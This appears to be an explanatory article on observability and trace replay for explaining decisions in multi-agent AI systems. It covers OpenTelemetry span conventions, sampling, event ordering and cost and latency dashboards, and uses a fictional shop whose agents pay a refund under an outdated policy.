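# Observability and trace replay for explaining the decisions of multi-agent AI systems

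## Agents, traces and the question of why

In software engineering, observability is the practice of recording enough of a program's activity that people can work out from the outside what it did. Engineers have extended the practice to multi-agent AI systems, in which several language models each handle part of a task. They have also added trace replay, which reruns a finished episode from its record, sometimes with one step changed. They use these methods to control costs, repair faults, and explain decisions to customers or regulators who ask for reasons. Researchers disagree about how well the records explain decisions, partly because "why did it do that?" combines several questions.

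### Agents and orchestrators

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent runs such a model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a database query, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as new text, and the model chooses again until the task ends or a limit stops the loop. The AI developer Anthropic, in *How we built our multi-agent research system*, describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, stress that the agent is the whole system, including memory and tools, and that the language model is only its reasoning engine. This distinction matters when something goes wrong, because the fault may be in a tool or a stored document rather than in the model.

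In a multi-agent system, several agents share a task by passing messages, handing over work or using common memory. Many such systems have an orchestrator, an agent that splits up the task, delegates the parts and assembles the results. The orchestrator in Anthropic's research product writes a plan, starts three to five subagents that search in parallel, and then decides whether to search further. Each subagent works in its own context window (the text a model can process at one time) and returns only a condensed result, so no single agent has access to the whole run (one execution of the system on one task, from request to outcome).

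Anthropic's engineers found that agents behave differently from one run to the next, even with identical prompts. When users complained that the agents were missing obvious information, the engineers could not tell, until they added full tracing, whether the cause was a bad search query, a poor choice of source or a failing tool.

### Metrics, logs, spans and traces

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting this kind of data, and its *Observability primer* defines the terms. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the error rate or the count of refunds per hour. A log is a timestamped message from a component, often with nothing to connect it to a particular request. A span records one operation, including its name, start and end times, attributes (details such as which model answered) and a pointer to the operation that called it. A trace is all the spans from one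 run, linked by a shared identifier. The code that produces the spans is called instrumentation.

Spans and traces come from the engineering of large websites. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described the tracing system Google built for its own services. One web search could involve thousands of machines, and an engineer who saw only the total delay might be unable to guess which service was at fault, or why. Dapper gave each request a trace identifier and recorded each operation as a span, with its own identifier and its parent's, so that the spans formed a tree. Google put the instrumentation into a few libraries that nearly all its programs used, so most programmers had no extra work to do. To keep the overhead low, Dapper recorded only a sample of requests, and one in thousands was enough for many purposes. For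 privacy, it stored the names of the calls between machines but not their contents.

Those last two choices work well for finding a slow server but less well for explaining what an agent did. Somebody who asks about a particular refund needs the trace of that run, including the text the agent acted on. The tree also does not establish that anything in a parent's message affected what the child did. Sigelman and colleagues describe the link between a span and its parent as causal, which is true in the sense that one operation called the other.

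Replay developed separately, in debugging. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a tool that began at Mozilla as a way to debug the Firefox browser. Processors are mostly deterministic, meaning that the same instructions with the same inputs give the same results. The tool therefore records what enters a program from outside, chiefly the operating system's responses and the timing of interruptions, and supplies it again when it reruns the program. On important workloads with little parallel computation, the slowdown was less than a factor of two. O'Callahan and colleagues state that the replay matches the original run on the condition that the recording has captured every input and every source of nondeterminism.

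Exact replay is harder with agents because the language model often runs on a provider's server, outside the engineer's control, and usually picks its words partly at random. Software can play back the model's recorded answers as long as nothing changes. Once an engineer alters a step, the recording no longer covers what follows, so the model has to generate new answers.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, combines the two traditions. It recommends that every agent call emit an event with two identifiers, one shared by all agents on the task and one for the call that triggered it, and it compares working with these traces to using a debugger for distributed systems. In the handbook, "replaying" a trace means going through the record up to the failure and inspecting the state at each step. Most research on explanation uses the word more strictly, to mean running the episode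 again with recorded results in place of some or all live calls.

### A refund that went wrong

A fictional example will help to keep the questions apart. An online shop handles refunds with four agents. The planner is the orchestrator. The records agent looks up orders, the policy agent looks up the refund rules, and the payments agent sends the money. A customer returns a pair of headphones that cost 90 euros, with the box open. Under the shop's current policy, opened goods earn a refund of 40 euros. An older policy, which nobody has removed from the document store, granted the full price. The run has six steps:

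1. The planner receives the request.
2. The records agent fetches the order: headphones, 90 euros, returned open.
3. The policy agent searches the document store and retrieves the outdated policy.
4. The policy agent sends the planner the figure of 90 euros, with the document and its date attached.
5. The planner does not check the date, and instructs the payments agent to pay 90 euros.
6. The payments agent pays.

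Every operation finishes normally, and no component raises an error. The check that the planner omitted leaves no span, because instrumentation records only operations that take place.

### Four questions in one

OpenTelemetry lists "Why is this happening?" among the questions that observability helps answer. Philosophers and psychologists have long noticed that such questions are incomplete. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of that literature for AI researchers, Miller (2017) reports that most authors take a why-question to have the form "Why P rather than Q?", with Q often left unspoken. For example, the shop paid 90 euros rather than 40 because of the version of the policy, but it paid 90 euros rather than nothing because the customer had a valid order and both versions allow some refund on opened goods. Even with the alternative fixed at 40 euros, four different questions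 remain.

Someone who asks why may simply want to know what happened. The six steps answer that question, and a good trace records them. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some why-questions have no implied alternative and call for an unbroken causal chain over time. How complete that chain is depends on what the software recorded. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that agent logs are generally rich in operational detail, but fewer include the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted.

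Another question is which component was responsible. Researchers call answering it failure attribution, and many of them attribute a failure to the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. Under that rule, the policy agent is responsible because of step 3. A manager at the shop might well disagree. If the planner's instructions require it to verify documents, the planner failed at its job, and so perhaps did the employee who left the old policy in the store. More data would not settle this disagreement, because it is about who was supposed to do what.

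People may also want to know what would have changed the outcome. Retrieving the current policy would have, and a date check at step 5 presumably would have too. A 50-euro limit on the payments agent would also have stopped the payment, although that agent did nothing wrong, so a remedy doesn't necessarily show which agent was at fault. Each remedy is also a prediction until somebody tries it. A planner instructed to check dates might read the date and still pay 90 euros.

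The last question is what inside the model produced the choice. Why did the planner's model go straight from the policy agent's message to an order for payment? Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, get part of the way by measuring which piece of the history pushed the model towards its action. They reveal the history one component at a time and note the probability that the model gives to the action *a* it in fact took. The score of component *i* is the gain

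gᵢ = log p(a | C₁ … Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁ … Cᵢ₋₁),

where C₁ to Cᵢ are the components revealed so far. Suppose that the probability of "pay 90 euros" rises from 0.05 to 0.90 when the policy agent's message appears. The gain is then the natural logarithm of 18, about 2.9, and the message is a strong candidate for what drove the payment. One of their own cases also concerns a refund: a customer asks about a late parcel, and the agent issues a refund because its memory holds earlier refunds with high scores. Nothing in that run counts as an error, so failure attribution has nothing to look for, yet the question of why is a fair one. The evidence is thin so far, with eight purpose-built runs of a single model. The score also depends on the order of arrival, so a component that matters only in combination with a later one gets little credit.

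Even a perfect score of this kind would connect text to action and leave out the computation in between. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) examined that computation. They had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, browse live websites and choose each action from a list. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, the model named something that was not on the list. A probe, which is a simple classifier, could predict these invented actions from the network's internal activations before the model wrote anything. It scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary traces do not record these activations. Pushing the activations along a direction found by such a probe corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones, but the push lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the format of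 the list. Adjusting selected parts of the network fixed at most 8.9% of cases. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that their tools can detect a decision and steer it without explaining how the model makes it.

Since the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposes testing an explanation indirectly, by whether it helps people predict what the model will do on related inputs. The explanation "the planner ignores dates" passes if the planner also accepts an expired discount list. "The planner trusts whatever the policy agent sends" implies more predictions, so it can fail in more ways.

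### Five views and two disputes

This field has five competing views of what counts as an explanation. Reliability engineers hold the operations view, in which an explanation consists of operating figures that lead an engineer from a symptom to a faulty part. These figures include cost, delay, error rate and drift (a change over time relative to a reference period). According to Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, monitoring should establish "what's broken, and why". Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025) extend this approach to agents in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*.

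The audit view requires a complete record from which an outsider can reconstruct the decision. It appeals to people concerned with accountability, including Zhu and colleagues. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) build explanations in which each claim that a requirement was met points to an entry in the trace.

On the transcript view, a careful reader can find the cause of an agent's decision in the text of the run. That reader may be a person or an LLM judge (a language model that grades or diagnoses traces). *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls such analysis a primary way to understand agents that now work for hours or days.

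The reasoning view is that we can look for an agent's reasons in its recorded reasoning, the text the model writes before it acts. The orchestrator built by Anthropic's engineers plans in such text, which gives the view practical support. However, Vineis and colleagues relay a warning that this text can create an illusion of explainability.

The experimental view treats an explanation as a claim about what would have happened if one thing in the run had been different, which only a rerun with that one thing changed can support. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) defend a strict version of this view in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. *VERSE* (2026), a study of automatic improvement of agent software, supports the view with its finding that a reader of a trace can usually tell what kind of failure occurred but is much less reliable at identifying the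 step where it happened.

Two disputes divide people within each of these views. The first is whether a replay reproduces the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored exact snapshots of a test environment at 24 points and continued from each with a fixed script and no language model. The continuations departed from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases when simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

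The other dispute is whether the experiments identify a cause. A rerun that succeeds after a correction may have succeeded because of the correction or by chance. The title of *Repair or Resample?* (2026) refers to this ambiguity. *ReplayRCA* (2026) addresses it with a placebo, the same restart with the original action left unchanged, and credits a correction only with the difference in success rates. Suppose the shop restarts its planner at step 5 with nothing changed, and four runs out of ten pay the correct 40 euros. Five correct payments out of ten after a correction would then be weak evidence that the correction had any effect.

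## How a multi-agent run is recorded

All five views use the same spans, which software writes while the agents work. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI define a name and a list of attributes for each kind of operation these spans record. Under these conventions, the refund run would produce a tree of fifteen to twenty spans, and with the default settings none of them would contain the figure of 90 euros.

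### The refund, span by span

The outermost span is `invoke_workflow`, which covers a coordinated process involving several agents. Inside it, an `invoke_agent` span covers each agent's work. Inside those are spans for calls to a language model (usually named `chat`), to tools (`execute_tool`) and to document stores (`retrieval`). The shop's trace would look roughly like this:

| Span | Caller | Contents by default | Contents if the shop opts in |
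|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_workflow` refund | none | workflow name, times | the customer's request, the final answer |
| `invoke_agent` planner | workflow | agent name and version | the planner's instructions and messages |
| `invoke_agent` records | planner | agent name and version | the question and the reply |
| `execute_tool` get_order | records agent | tool name, call identifier | order number; headphones, 90 euros, opened |
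| `invoke_agent` policy | planner | agent name and version | the reply: 90 euros, with document and date |
| `retrieval` | policy agent | identifier of the document store | search query, documents found |
| `invoke_agent` payments | planner | agent name and version | the instruction to pay 90 euros |
| `execute_tool` send_payment | payments agent | tool name, call identifier | the amount and the confirmation |
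| `chat` (several) | each agent | provider, model, settings, token counts | everything the model read and wrote |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also define `create_agent`, a span for setting up an agent on a remote service. The shop would probably have done that weeks before the refund, so the span would belong to another trace. The refund's trace would be connected to it only by the agent's identifier and version. The version matters if somebody rewrote the planner's instructions between the refund and the complaint.

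In a later version of the document, OpenTelemetry added `invoke_workflow` and restricted it to frameworks that distinguish a workflow from an agent. CrewAI, which groups agents into "crews", makes that distinction. ADK uses an agent to coordinate the others, so its outermost span is another `invoke_agent` span. A search for workflows would therefore find the refund in CrewAI but miss it in ADK.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines how to record model calls. It requires only two attributes on every call, the type of operation and the provider. Where the information is available, the span also holds the model requested, the model that answered, settings such as the temperature and random seed, the number of tokens (word fragments) in and out, and the reason the model stopped. The provider recorded is the instrumentation's best guess. Several companies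 offer models through the same interface as OpenAI, so a call labelled `openai` may have gone to one of them instead.

An investigator would most want to see step 3, where the policy agent retrieved the outdated policy. If the shop opts in, the retrieval span lists the documents found. Each entry should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score, but a date is not required. If the old policy's identifier is `doc_456`, whoever reads the trace has to look up the document, which an employee may have deleted by then.

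Step 4 has no span because none of the predefined operations covers sending a message from one agent to another. The policy agent's message appears in the trace only as the output of that agent's span and as part of the input to the planner's next model call, and recording either is opt-in.

### Why the text is missing by default

OpenTelemetry advises against recording instructions, prompts and answers by default because they are sensitive and often large. Storing them costs money, may conflict with regulations, and can expose customers' conversations to everyone who needs to check response times. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in, and OpenTelemetry similarly warns that they may contain sensitive information. Anthropic follows the same policy in its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on its Claude models. The spans hold durations, model names and tool names by default, and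 the operator has to turn on recording for anything the agent reads or writes.

A developer who wants to record the text can put it directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to settings such as testing before release. For live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference on the span. It has not yet defined a common format for these references.

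Under either option, the recorded text may differ from what the model received. Instrumentation may filter or shorten messages, and the developer's code may alter them before storing them. Removing a customer's name rarely matters for an explanation, but shortening a long message might cut off the date of the policy. A reader could then wrongly conclude that the planner never had the date.

### A standard that is still changing

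The conventions are in "Development" status, so names and attributes may still change. According to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could have their own version numbers. That repository had no official release as of 21 August. The old address now contains only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*.

Greptime (2026) lists changes to the vocabulary in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the provider attribute. It also stopped recording each message as a separate event, because long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search. Version 1.40 added the retrieval span, and version 1.41 added `invoke_workflow` and a count of reasoning tokens, which shows how much a model reasoned but not what it wrote.

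OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells developers whose instrumentation uses version 1.36 or earlier to keep that version as the default and offer the newest one as an option. This protects existing dashboards, but it can make attribute names inconsistent within a multi-agent trace. If a planner agent uses old instrumentation and a payments agent uses new, the provider's name will be recorded under two different attributes, and a search on either one will miss part of the run.

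Keeping up with these changes, and with changes in the agent frameworks, takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an attempt to have a team of agents do much of this work. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan, write the instrumentation and check its output against the conventions. Engineers review the plan and the code.

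### How the identifier travels

A trace stays intact only if the software passes the trace identifier along whenever one agent calls another, which engineers call context propagation. Suppose the planner and the payments agent run on different machines. The planner's software adds a `traceparent` header to its request, in a format defined by the World Wide Web Consortium. The header contains the trace identifier, the identifier of the calling span, and a flag that shows whether the caller is keeping this trace. The software on the other machine gives its own span the same trace identifier and names the planner's span as the parent. Without the header, that software would start a new trace, and the payment would appear unconnected to the refund request that led to it.

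Programs on the same machine can pass the information in an environment variable, a named setting that one program gives to another program it starts. Anthropic's Agent SDK, for example, runs the agent as a separate process, which reads the variable `TRACEPARENT` and attaches its spans to those of the application that started it. The process then passes the variable to each shell command the agent runs, so a command that records its own spans adds them to the same tree. When an agent starts a subagent, the subagent's model and tool calls appear beneath the tool call that launched it, and the whole chain of delegation forms one trace.

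If an agent runs on a provider's servers, the customer cannot instrument it from inside, so the provider has to supply the spans. On 14 October, Anthropic announced in *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) that customers could export OpenTelemetry traces from Claude Managed Agents (its hosted agent service), its Messages API (the interface for calling a model directly) and its SDKs. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that the feature launched in public beta. By early November, Anthropic had added Databricks MLflow as a supported destination, according to Daws (2026) in *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces*.

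### Lost spans and sampling

Some spans never reach storage. By default, the Agent SDK exports traces in batches every five seconds, so if the agent's process is killed between exports, the latest batch is lost. If the collecting server is unreachable, the agent keeps running and the data is lost without an error message in the application. A missing `execute_tool` span is therefore weak evidence that the agent never called the tool.

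Operators also discard traces on purpose to save money. In the simplest form of sampling, software decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace, and the flag in the `traceparent` header passes that decision to every agent. If each of the shop's four agents instead independently kept one run in ten, only one run in 10,000 would have a complete trace.

A shop that keeps the traces of a random 1% of its runs has a 1% chance of having the trace a particular customer's complaint concerns. If the old policy causes ten wrong refunds in a week, the chance of having a trace of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Sampling rules can do better than random selection, but they have little information to use early in a run. OpenTelemetry recommends that software set certain attributes when a span for a model call opens, so that sampling rules can use them. These are the operation type,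 provider, requested model, and server address and port, none of which distinguishes a wrong refund from a correct one.

Operators can also wait until a run ends and keep it only if it had errors or long delays. The refund run had neither, so it would be discarded. The shop could keep every run that contains a payment, since the span includes the tool's name by default, but somebody has to think of that rule in advance. The software also has to hold all of a run's spans until the run finishes, which can take hours.

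Prompts and answers kept in separate storage can be saved regardless of sampling. OpenTelemetry recommends that the upload code, if a developer has installed it, run whether or not the sampler keeps the span. The shop could then have the text of every refund conversation but the tree of calls for only a few.

### Calls and influences

Suppose the shop kept the trace and recorded all the text. The spans of the policy agent and the payments agent both have the planner's span as their parent, so they are siblings in the tree, with no line between them. Yet the mistake passed from the policy agent to the payments agent. The tree doesn't show this because parent links record only calls, while the information went from the document store to the policy agent, then to the planner and on to the payments agent.

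A reader can try to retrace that route by looking for the same content in one agent's output and another's input. This works well for something distinctive, such as an order number. The refund is harder to trace because the headphones also cost 90 euros. When the planner ordered the payment, its input contained that figure twice, once from the policy agent and once from the records agent. The planner may have followed the outdated policy, or it may have copied the price from the order and ignored the policy. The trace is consistent with both explanations, but removing the old policy would help only in the first case.

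OpenTelemetry lets a span link to spans other than its parent, but a developer has to know about a dependency to record it. Shared memory makes this harder, because one agent may write a note that another reads an hour later, in a different run, without either having called the other. Qian and colleagues calculate scores that measure how far each component shifts the probability of an action. These scores could help distinguish between the two stories about the 90 euros, but they require the full text and the model's probabilities, and a default trace contains neither.

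### Which came first

It is easier to establish whether a piece of information could have reached an agent in time when agents work one after another, because the order of events is clear. When they work at the same time on different machines, timestamps can show the wrong order because the machines' clocks differ slightly.

Suppose that an employee replaces the old policy at almost the same moment as the policy agent searches the store. The log entry for the replacement is stamped 10:00:00.100, and the agent's span is stamped 10:00:00.120, so the search seems to have missed a policy that was already there. But if the clock that stamped the replacement was 50 milliseconds behind, the replacement happened at 10:00:00.150, after the search, and the search worked correctly.

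The computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed in 1978, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, how to define order without relying on clocks. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, in any of three cases:

- *a* and *b* occur in the same process, and *a* comes first.
- *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

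If neither *a* → *b* nor *b* → *a* holds, the events are concurrent. Software can track this relation by giving each process a counter *C*. The process raises its counter at every event and attaches the value to every message it sends. The receiver then moves its own counter past the value it received. With these rules, *a* → *b* guarantees that *C*(*a*) < *C*(*b*). However, *C*(*a*) < *C*(*b*) does not guarantee that *a* → *b*, because concurrent events can also have different counter values.

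The relation is useful for ruling out explanations. If *a* did not happen before *b*, then *a* cannot have influenced *b* through any recorded channel. An event that did happen before *b* may have influenced it, but the order alone doesn't prove that it did. The record also has to include every channel. In the example, the employee and the policy agent exchange no messages, so the two events look concurrent in their own logs. The document store handled both the replacement and the search, so a numbered log kept by the store would show which came first.

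OpenTelemetry's conventions require the input messages for each model call to be recorded in the order the model received them. Between agents, the conventions supply parent links and timestamps. The parent links show that the planner called both the records agent and the policy agent, but if it called them at the same time, the links don't show which agent searched first.

### Watching from inside and from outside

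Most agent software records its own activity through code inside the framework. An alternative is to observe the agent from outside, at the points where it exchanges data with the rest of the computer. Wang and colleagues describe a research tool of each kind in their survey.

AgentTrace, by AlSayyad and colleagues, records a run from inside the agent's program. It inspects the agent's Python code and wraps the public methods, so that each call produces an event with its arguments and return value. It also records model calls and any reasoning the agent exposes, and links all of these with shared trace identifiers. In the shop, it could show that the planner called a method named `request_payment` with the argument 90. It would not show what happened in a separate program that the method started, unless that program was also instrumented.

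AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues, monitors agents from outside their code with eBPF, a facility for running small programs in the Linux kernel. Some of its probes sit at the interface to the encryption library, where text going to and from the model is still readable. Others monitor the kernel for effects on the system, such as a new process. AgentSight needs no changes to the agent's code and can detect a program that the agent starts without reporting it. However, it does not record events in the agent's own terms. If the planner and the policy agent run in the same process, a message between them does not pass through any point that the probes monitor. The probes capture it only when the planner includes it in its next model call, and someone then has to work out which agent made that call.

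OpenTelemetry (2026) also has a tool of this type, its eBPF instrumentation, and released version 1.0.0 on 30 October. The tool collects metrics and traces from running Linux applications without changes to their source code, starting with request rates, errors, delays and the connections between services. These would help the shop find a slow payments service, but to explain the 90 euros, the shop would still need the text and a way to tell its agents apart.

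### What research systems leave out

For their survey, Wang and colleagues searched digital libraries for work on agent logs and found 117 candidate papers. They kept those that dealt directly with records from language-model agents and gave enough detail for comparison. They then added others by checking leading conferences and journals and searching by hand for recent work. The final set contained 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026.

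Only 16 of the 90 are mainly about producing logs, and the survey's first three findings rest on those 16. Wang and colleagues compared them on ten yes-or-no criteria about where, what and how a system records. The criteria are fairly strict. A system that saves prompts and answers gets no credit for recording reasoning unless it also saves explicit plans or rationales, and naming the agent that acted doesn't count as recording its permissions.

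These systems record local operations, such as model and tool calls, more consistently than the links between agents. A log needs to preserve which agents were dealing with each other, as well as both ends of each exchange. Some systems do this. For example, ReDel, a toolkit for agents that create other agents, saves the agents' messages and their changing relationships.

Wang and colleagues' second finding is that agent logs seldom contain reasoning or permissions, which they attribute to how hard this information is for software to obtain. Software can observe a tool call, but it can log reasoning only if the model exposes it, and providers may hide or summarise it. When the reasoning is missing, analysts can only guess at it later. For example, a tool called Watson reconstructs possible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs, so its reconstruction is a hypothesis rather than part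 of the record.

According to the third finding, most systems record from inside the framework, and only a few also observe from outside. A design by Vispute and colleagues does both, storing the agent's intent, evidence and changes of plan alongside operations visible at the system's boundaries.

The survey's findings rest on only sixteen studies. It also excluded industrial documentation and tool papers that lacked technical and empirical detail, so its findings describe research systems better than commercial products. At least one product records more about permissions than the typical research system does. Anthropic's Agent SDK can log whether each tool call was allowed or denied, and it has a separate span for the time an agent spends waiting for a person's approval.

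By default, those events identify the account the application uses to call Anthropic, not the customer the agent acted for. Unless the shop's developers attach the customer's identity to each request, every refund in the log will appear under the same account.

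## The operations view: cost, latency, drift and compliance on a dashboard

A shop that handles thousands of refunds a day records far more spans than anyone can read. In the operations view, engineers summarize the spans in a few figures, plot those figures over time, and open individual traces only when a figure looks wrong.

Moshkovich and Zeltyn compare the engineers who run agents to doctors watching a patient's vital signs. A high temperature gives the doctor a reason to look for an infection, but doesn't identify it. Agents often get worse without crashing, so an engineer who waits for a failure will discover the problem late. Someone also has to decide which of the day's thousands of runs to explain, and a change in the totals is usually the best guide available.

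*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024, gives this argument some support. Among serious incidents, 49.8% showed up as poor performance, 35.7% as failed deployments and only 14.5% as invalid output from a model. Aggregate figures are good for catching the first two. But people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of all the generative AI incidents, against 13.7% in other cloud services, and users often had to report invalid output themselves.

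Bajaj (2026) gives a less favourable estimate in *Evaluation Blindness*, classing 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Bajaj drew on court documents, regulatory filings and published postmortems, which seldom include faults that an alarm caught early. Microsoft's records probably have the opposite bias, since a fault that nobody notices is never recorded as an incident. Neither sample consists of multi-agent systems, so it is plausible but unproven that most faults in such systems first appear in the totals.

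Honeycomb's *Observability vs. Monitoring for AI Systems* (2026) adds that an alarm covers only the failures somebody predicted. Honeycomb sells observability software and benefits from this argument, but it explains why every figure on a dashboard should link to traces. Engineers can then investigate questions that the panel's designers didn't anticipate.

### Cost

The cost panel should show tokens and money for each agent and each tool. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) computes the cost of a run from its input tokens *x*, its output tokens *y* and their prices:

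cost = p_in · x + p_out · y

The panel also needs terms for tool fees and for cached input, which the provider has stored from an earlier call and sells at a discount. *SurveyWeave* (2026) describes a team of agents that writes literature surveys and runs on a model priced at 2 dollars per million new input tokens and 10 cents per million cached ones. At those prices, a planner that rereads a 10,000-token history costs 2 cents if the cache has expired and a tenth of a cent if it hasn't. Agents reread their history at every step, so the difference adds up. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, cite a measurement in which cached history made up about 59.5% of the estimated cost. A caching fault can therefore raise the bill even when the agents do the same work.

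To split costs between agents, a team must decide whether an agent's cost includes that of its subagents. In *SurveyWeave*, the drafting agent's own calls cost $6.00 per survey, or $12.17 with the calls of the subagents it started. An engineer needs the lower figure when trying to shorten the agent's prompt and the higher one when considering whether to remove the agent. If a dashboard shows the higher figure and also lists the subagents separately, it counts their cost twice.

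Cost per run is misleading on its own because an agent that gives up early costs little. Cost per success corrects for this by dividing total spending, including spending on failed runs, by the number of successes. If the shop's current setup costs 0.40 dollars per run and succeeds 80% of the time, it costs 0.50 dollars per success. An alternative that costs 0.30 dollars per run but succeeds 50% of the time costs 0.60 dollars per success. The gap widens if each failure also takes 5 dollars of an employee's time to repair, since the average request then costs 1.40 dollars with the current setup and 2.80 dollars with the alternative.

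Savings also depend on which calls the panel counts. Creadore and Woakz (2026) audited the figures of one AI application, Praxa, in *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things*. A technique for condensing an agent's history appeared to cut the input to the next call by 94.39%, but the condensing also required a call, and the saving across both calls was 46.54%.

No version of this panel measures harm. Liu and Li recommend recording resources, money and risk in separate fields for each event, because an action that uses very few tokens, such as deleting a file, can do irreversible damage.

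The most useful traces to link to are those of expensive failures, each next to a cheaper run of the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 programming problems four times each. Accuracy tended to level off or peak at intermediate cost. In the most expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files, which is easy to see in a trace but can't be seen from the total cost.

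### One agent or several

Operators of a multi-agent system will want to know whether the extra agents are worth their cost. Anthropic reported in 2025 that agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. *The Harness Effect* (2026) calls these figures the most informative public measurement. They imply that a multi-agent system uses a little under four times as many tokens as a single agent.

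Measurements on newer models vary more. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, gave seven models 1,514 data-analysis tasks, with and without an arrangement in which a planner delegates to specialists and a verifier checks their results. The effect depended on how each model behaved when it worked alone:

| Behaviour when working alone | Models | Cost with several agents | Change in accuracy |
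|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects the data before answering | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | 1.69 times | −5.0 points |
| Often answers without looking | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | 4.0 times | +22.8 points |
| Often gives up | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | 2.3 times | +1.8 points |

For the strongest models, the shop would pay more for worse answers. In the middle row, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from about 21% to 56%, but if its costs rose fourfold like those of its group, each correct answer cost about one and a half times as much as before.

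Other comparisons also find that multi-agent systems cost more, with mixed results. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), using several agents cost 2.02 times as much as using one on 120 compound questions, and raised the average quality score from 1.695 to 1.797 out of 2. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 configurations and found that single agents achieved 1.6 to 5 times as many successes per token as the multi-agent designs. Compared with a single agent, multi-agent performance ranged from 80.8% higher, on financial analysis that agents could divide into parallel parts, to 70% lower, on planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before.

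Several agents might do better than one simply because they use more tokens. To test this, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both the same budget of reasoning tokens on questions that require chaining several facts. Single agents did as well or better, except when the researchers made it hard enough for them to use their context. *SwarmBench* (2026) let a single agent keep revising until it had spent as much as a group of agents, and the group still did better on three of four tasks. The paper attributes this partly to each subagent's narrower context and partly to the orchestrator's use of models with different strengths.

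*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent fell as small teams of coding agents grew, then rose again once the teams passed an efficient size. Because such results depend so much on the task and model, the shop can't take a multiplier from the literature. It would have to send a sample of its own requests through a single agent and plot the cost per success of both setups.

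### Latency

An average hides the slow runs, so the latency panel should show percentiles. If the shop sorts 1,000 refunds from fastest to slowest, the 95th percentile is the duration of number 950. The acceptable latency depends on the job. In 15 of the 20 deployed systems that *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) studied closely, agents could work in the background, and waits of several minutes were acceptable. The other five, which included voice agents, had to respond in real time.

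When agents work in parallel, adding up the durations of their spans overstates the wait. Suppose the planner starts the records agent and the policy agent together, they take 8 and 20 seconds, and the payments agent then takes 5. The spans add up to 33 seconds, but the customer waits 25, because only the policy agent and the payments agent are on the critical path, the chain of operations that determines when the run ends. Making the policy agent twice as fast would shorten the wait by 10 seconds, but speeding up the records agent would not shorten it at all.

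For the same reason, latency doesn't always rise in proportion to the number of calls. The health-checkup system made 1.70 times as many model calls with several agents but took 1.31 times as long. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team of agents built on a small model answered in 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 21.8 seconds for the same model working alone. The team's calls ran one after another, but each had a short prompt.

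Long chains of calls often include a slow one, even when each component is rarely slow. If each call is slow 1% of the time and slow calls occur independently, a run of fifty sequential calls avoids every slow one with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. About 39.5% of runs will therefore contain at least one slow call, although the panel for each component shows that 99% of its calls are fast. If slow calls come in bursts, for instance when a provider is overloaded, fewer runs are affected, but those runs contain more slow calls on average.

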